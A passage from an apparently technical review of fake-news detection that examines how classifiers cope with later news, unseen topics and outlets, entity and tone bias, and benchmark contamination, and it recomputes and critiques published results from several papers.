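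Summaries can also drop claims that look like mere tone. The negative version of the riot post begins with "This is what they're hiding from you on the media", which the summary leaves out. That sentence alleges a cover-up, which could be false even if every detail about the clean-up is true.

Readers know from satire's exaggerated tone not to take it literally, so a neutral rewrite can turn a joke into a plain false statement. In the LUN dataset, which labels satire as fake, neutralising the tone removes some of the best evidence for that label. On a platform that allows satire, the same rewriting could cause a classifier to flag harmless jokes as hoaxes.

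Scoring both the original article and its neutral version can limit these losses. A large gap between the scores would suggest that the wording affected the verdict, although the rewriting might also have changed a fact. A moderator could then compare the two texts and decide whether the emotional language describes a real event or creates a false impression.

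## Testing classifiers on later news and unseen events

A classifier can score well on a random split by relying on old word associations. To show that it has learned anything else, researchers need to test it on news where those associations no longer hold.

### Three ways that news changes

Later news can differ from a classifier's training data in several ways, and each calls for a different test. An old hoax may reappear with only the town's name changed. A familiar name may appear in fake stories more or less often than before, as Lionel Messi's did in the Weibo counts of Zhu and colleagues. The topic or the outlet can also be new, as with the first reports of COVID-19.

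| Change | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Replace the names with invented ones, in the evidence as well as the claim | The verdict changes |
| New relation between a name and the truth | Use later items that name people from the training data | Errors follow the name's old record |
| New topic or outlet | Leave a topic, event or outlet out of training | Accuracy falls even though the dates are the same |

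A temporal split mixes all three, so a lower score on later news could come from any of them. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Murayama and colleagues found that masking names helped much more on a dataset with a new topic and format than on later claims from the same collection. Researchers could separate the causes by grouping the later items by whether their names and topics appeared in the training data, then counting the errors in each group.

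### Retraining and forecasting

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT once and measured an 18-point fall when they tested it on the newest Weibo-20 posts. A platform can retrain its classifier as new labels arrive. In *Learn over Past, Evolve for Future*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) trained a new BERT classifier for each quarter of 2020 on posts going back to 2016. Their macro F1 averaged 0.863 across the quarters. The paper does not report results on a random split of the same posts, so it is unclear how much of the usual loss retraining avoids.

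EANN tries to hide the topic from the classifier. Hu and colleagues instead predict which topics will be common next, using a method called FTT:

1. A program groups the training posts into topics by similarity of meaning.
2. It calculates each topic's share of the posts in every past quarter.
3. A forecasting tool predicts the next quarter's share from the topic's long-term trend and seasonal pattern.
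4. Training gives more weight to posts on topics that the tool expects to be common and less to those on fading topics, within limits of 0.3 and 2. Posts on topics with no predictable pattern keep a weight of 1.

Some stories do return at the same time of year. In the third quarter of 2019, a Weibo post reported that Yang Guilan had lost an exam admission ticket on the No. 104 bus. A year later, what looks like the same hoax had Yang Guilan leaving an admission letter on the No. 818 bus, so the name was still a useful clue. In a rumour about strangers coming to steal children, the place changed from Funing County to Baoding but the wording stayed similar, so a classifier that had learned the wording could recognise the new version.

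The table gives macro F1 for each quarter. The version of EANN hides the year of a post.

| Test period | BERT | EANN | BERT with FTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first quarter | 0.834 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| 2020, second quarter | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.901 |
| 2020, third quarter | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| 2020, fourth quarter | 0.846 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.875 |

Nearly two thirds of FTT's total gain came from the fourth quarter, so a test over more years might give a different average. Judging by the published scores, FTT lowered the false-alarm rate from about 7.6% to 6.6% and raised the share of fakes caught from about 80% to 82%. In one example, BERT assigned a 67% probability of being fake to a true report that the Barcelona footballer Umtiti had tested positive for COVID-19. With FTT, the probability was 37%.

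Hu and colleagues also sorted the test posts by topic. BERT's macro F1 was 0.843 on topics that had appeared in training and 0.873 on new ones. One would expect the reverse if new topics were the main difficulty. This may be because the grouping program can assign a post to a new topic even when its wording resembles older hoaxes. The familiar topics also contained mostly real posts, which tends to lower the F1 score for the fake class.

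Hu and colleagues acknowledge that FTT can't forecast a topic that has never appeared. Its weights also depend on how common a topic is, not on how many of its posts are fake, so it offers no direct protection when a name that appeared mostly in fake posts starts to appear mostly in real ones, or vice versa.

### Unseen topics and outlets

Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025), in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, also change how much each training item counts, but they use the classifier's own confidence to set the weights. Their system, FNDCD, uses a post's text, reposts and comments. It assumes that some training items mainly reflect a particular event, such as an election, and that a classifier should learn less from them. Leaving aside a component that models the replies, an item's weight is

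w = πp / (πp + (1 − π)b)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the item's correct label, π is the assumed share of unbiased items, and b is the probability of that label if the item is biased. Gong and colleagues set π to 0.7 for their English training data. If b is 0.5, an item whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, while one whose correct label gets 0.1 has a weight of 0.32.

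Lowering the weight of difficult items can strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a classifier has learned that stories about Marlow are fake 90% of the time. Out of ten such stories, the nine fake ones each get a weight of 0.81 and the genuine one gets 0.32, so fake stories make up 96% of the weighted total. ENDEF does the reverse, giving more influence to items whose names suggest the wrong label. Lowering the weight of difficult items makes more sense if they are difficult because someone mislabelled them.

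Gong and colleagues trained FNDCD on general news and tested it on COVID-19 posts in a different language. The errors in the table are estimates based on the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Test data | Method | Accuracy | Fakes caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts | Always "fake" | 0.634 | 100% | 100% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.623 | 73% | 56% |
| | FNDCD | 0.754 | 88% | 45% |
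| English posts | Always "fake" | 0.630 | 100% | 100% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.603 | 51% | 24% |
| | FNDCD | 0.693 | 84% | 56% |

Always answering "fake" would have been more accurate than any of the eight rival methods on either test, so outperforming them is weak evidence that a method works. FNDCD was more accurate than that baseline too, but on the English test it wrongly labelled about 83 of the 148 genuine items as fake, compared with 36 for RoBERTa. It also needs readers' reactions, and few exist when a story breaks. The English items had an average of 1,015 posts each, collected over more than 100 days.

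A constant answer also explains some of the results in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* by Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026). They classified English articles about the war in Ukraine as propaganda or mainstream news. Their basic model used only fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. A larger "neurosymbolic" model added the article's genre, its topic, and counts of 23 persuasion techniques such as loaded language. They expected these features to carry over to new outlets better than individual words.

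They tested both models with a random split and three harder ones. One used new outlets. In another, the models trained on left-leaning mainstream outlets and were tested on right-leaning ones. In the last, they trained on highly credible mainstream outlets and were tested on less credible ones. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/73, and the F1 scores are consistent with the same total, so the results appear to come from 73 articles, 58 of them propaganda and 15 mainstream. The counts in the table are based on these totals.

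| Split | Propaganda caught, text only | Mainstream flagged, text only | Propaganda caught, with features | Mainstream flagged, with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58 | 15 | 56 | 14 |
| New outlets | 0 | 0 | 57 | 14 |
| New political leaning | 58 | 15 | 49 | 13 |
| Lower credibility | 0 | 0 | 50 | 7 |

The text-only model gave every article in a split the same label. Faye and colleagues conclude that it lacks robustness and that the added features improve generalisation. But the text-only model probably failed to train properly, which makes it a poor baseline. It failed even on the random split, while a classifier using TF-IDF word scores had reached 98.5% on the same English collection. The larger model's accuracy never exceeded 79.45%, the score for labelling every article propaganda, and in three of the four splits it flagged nearly all the mainstream articles as propaganda.

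### Extracting the event

Counting persuasion techniques gives a classifier more information about style. *FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to make style matter less. A language model extracts the topic and main events from each article, which should remove much of the tone. It also assesses whether the article conflicts with common sense. A smaller model combines both outputs with the original article and learns how much weight to give the language model's advice.

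He and colleagues used temporal splits of Weibo21 and GossipCop. The table gives macro F1.

| Method | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| ENDEF | 0.765 | 0.768 |
| FactGuard, original article only | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| FactGuard, extracted events only | 0.690 | 0.769 |
| FactGuard without extracted events | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| FactGuard without the original article | 0.718 | 0.773 |
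| Full FactGuard | 0.801 | 0.805 |

The extracted events improved the full system by about three points on each dataset. On their own, they worked as well as the original article on GossipCop but much worse on Weibo21. The writing style of Weibo posts may contain useful evidence, or the language model, with only eight billion parameters, may have dropped important details.

The full version of FactGuard still receives the original article, including its names and emotional words. A smaller version trained to imitate it receives only that article, yet scored 0.788 on Weibo21 and 0.790 on GossipCop, so removing style from the input can't explain most of the improvement. The FactGuard paper doesn't test either version on articles with an altered tone, which would show whether they depend less on emotional words. It also uses a single random seed, so small differences between methods could be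 due to chance.

### When a model has already read the news

FactGuard's test articles are newer than its labelled training articles but older than the language models it uses. Neither dataset goes beyond 2021, so a language model from 2024 or 2025 may have been trained on the same stories and the fact-checks that debunked them. This is called contamination. A contaminated model can identify a hoax it has memorised and so appear able to judge unfamiliar news. FactGuard leaves this problem to future work.

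Xu and Yan argue that fake news tests are especially vulnerable because language models absorb both false claims and their corrections. They propose three tests:

- People write new real and fake claims, so the exact wording can't be in the model's training data. In the experiment, the researchers wrote 100 of each.
- A program collects claims from current social media posts, and the model judges them with the help of web search. The correct labels come days later, once fact-checkers agree.
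- A program replaces the names in an older dataset with invented ones, and the change in accuracy shows how much the model relied on them.

The live test comes closest to real use, but many online claims are never fact-checked, and those that are may differ from the rest. Of the 17 language models tested, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 87.8% accuracy on the live claims and a score of 0.718 on those written for the test.

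Xu and Yan also contaminated a model on purpose. They trained GPT-4o mini on test claims together with the correct answers, which raised its live score from 0.62 to 0.85. This live score combines accuracy with how often the model cites at least three sources. Their overall score barely changed, because it is

(1 + d) × (h + r) / 2

where h is the score on human-written claims, r is the live score and d is the change in accuracy after replacing names. Before contamination, this gives 1.03 × (0.40 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.53. Afterwards it gives 0.82 × (0.52 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.56.

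The combined score stayed stable because its two parts happened to offset each other. Xu and Yan take this stability as evidence that the score resists contamination, but a different model might gain more from memory than it lost when the names changed. The separate scores are therefore more informative. The experiment also suggests that live claims are useful only while they are new, because a later model can learn the answers.

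### Using names to find evidence

A system can use names as search terms instead of relying on their past association with fake news. *ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks the names most central to an article, searches for web pages that match all of them, and looks them up on Wikipedia. Several copies of a language model then examine the article's language, reasoning and factual claims. Two more copies debate whether the article is real or fake, and another decides.

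With DeepSeek-V3, ZoFia was 91.5% accurate on PolitiFact and 79.0% accurate on GossipCop, compared with 79.0% and 61.0% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The paper's F1 scores for DeepSeek-V3 alone are unreliable, because a two-class classifier with 79.0% accuracy must have a macro F1 of at least 0.44, but the published figure is 0.40.

Comparing ZoFia with and without searches gives a better measure of what searching adds. Removing the searches lowered macro F1 on GossipCop from 0.612 to 0.583 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.591 to 0.509 with the smaller Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3's score may have fallen less because the larger model reasons better without evidence, or because it remembers more of these old stories.

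Names also worked better than the other search terms. With Qwen3-32B as the model, ZoFia's macro F1 was 0.591 when it searched with names, 0.534 with keywords chosen by TF-IDF and 0.488 with the article's main claim.

To keep ZoFia from finding the answers in its searches, Wu and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites and allowed only pages from before the article's publication date. DeepSeek-V3 may still have seen the stories in training, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test ZoFia on the latest news. The date limit also prevents ZoFia from confirming the reported event. If an article reported on Monday that Marlow had opened a hospital that morning, ZoFia could find the plans for the hospital but no account of the opening.

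Searching can introduce another shortcut. Wu and colleagues warn that a single language model may take the availability of information as a sign that a story is true. Genuine news about a little-known person would then be more likely to be wrongly flagged as fake. ZoFia also still has one copy that looks for emotional language and superlatives, and removing that copy lowered macro F1 from 0.612 to 0.589 with DeepSeek-V3.

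### Do large language models solve the problem?

Some comparisons in which language models did poorly are out of date. In the FactGuard paper, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini scored below BERT on both datasets, but much stronger models have since replaced them. The tone bias described earlier was in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model, and may be weaker in larger ones.

The LiveFact benchmark by Xu and colleagues is a better guide to recent models. It tests 22 of them on 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025, with evidence available three days before each event, on the day, or three days after. Qwen3-235B, an open model, had the best overall score, 72.4%, and matched or beat the commercial models. Newer models would probably do better with the same evidence.

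No model can use evidence that doesn't exist yet. LiveFact contains 2,919 claims that eventually proved real or fake. Reviewers judged that the available evidence could settle 24% of them three days before the event, 96% on the day and over 99% three days later. The 96% figure may be too optimistic for ordinary use, because the events were prominent world news and a language model wrote the claims from the evidence that Xu and colleagues collected. A rumour about a small town might go unchecked for weeks.

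In one part of LiveFact, the correct answer is "ambiguous" when the evidence is insufficient. Xu and colleagues credit the better models with recognising when that is the case. But three days before the event, "ambiguous" is correct for 84% of the claims, so a model could reach that accuracy by always giving that answer. The test also needs to show that a model gives a definite answer when the evidence allows it.

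False details in an otherwise accurate article are a separate problem. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 6,798 fake articles written by language models. Models with explicit reasoning caught nearly all the completely invented stories but were much less reliable when a falsehood was subtle and surrounded by facts. The collection has no genuine articles, so a model could get a perfect score by calling everything fake.

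A true report can be made false by changing one figure, without altering its names or tone. Even a classifier free of entity bias and emotion bias could not detect the change from the words alone. It would need a reliable source for the correct figure.
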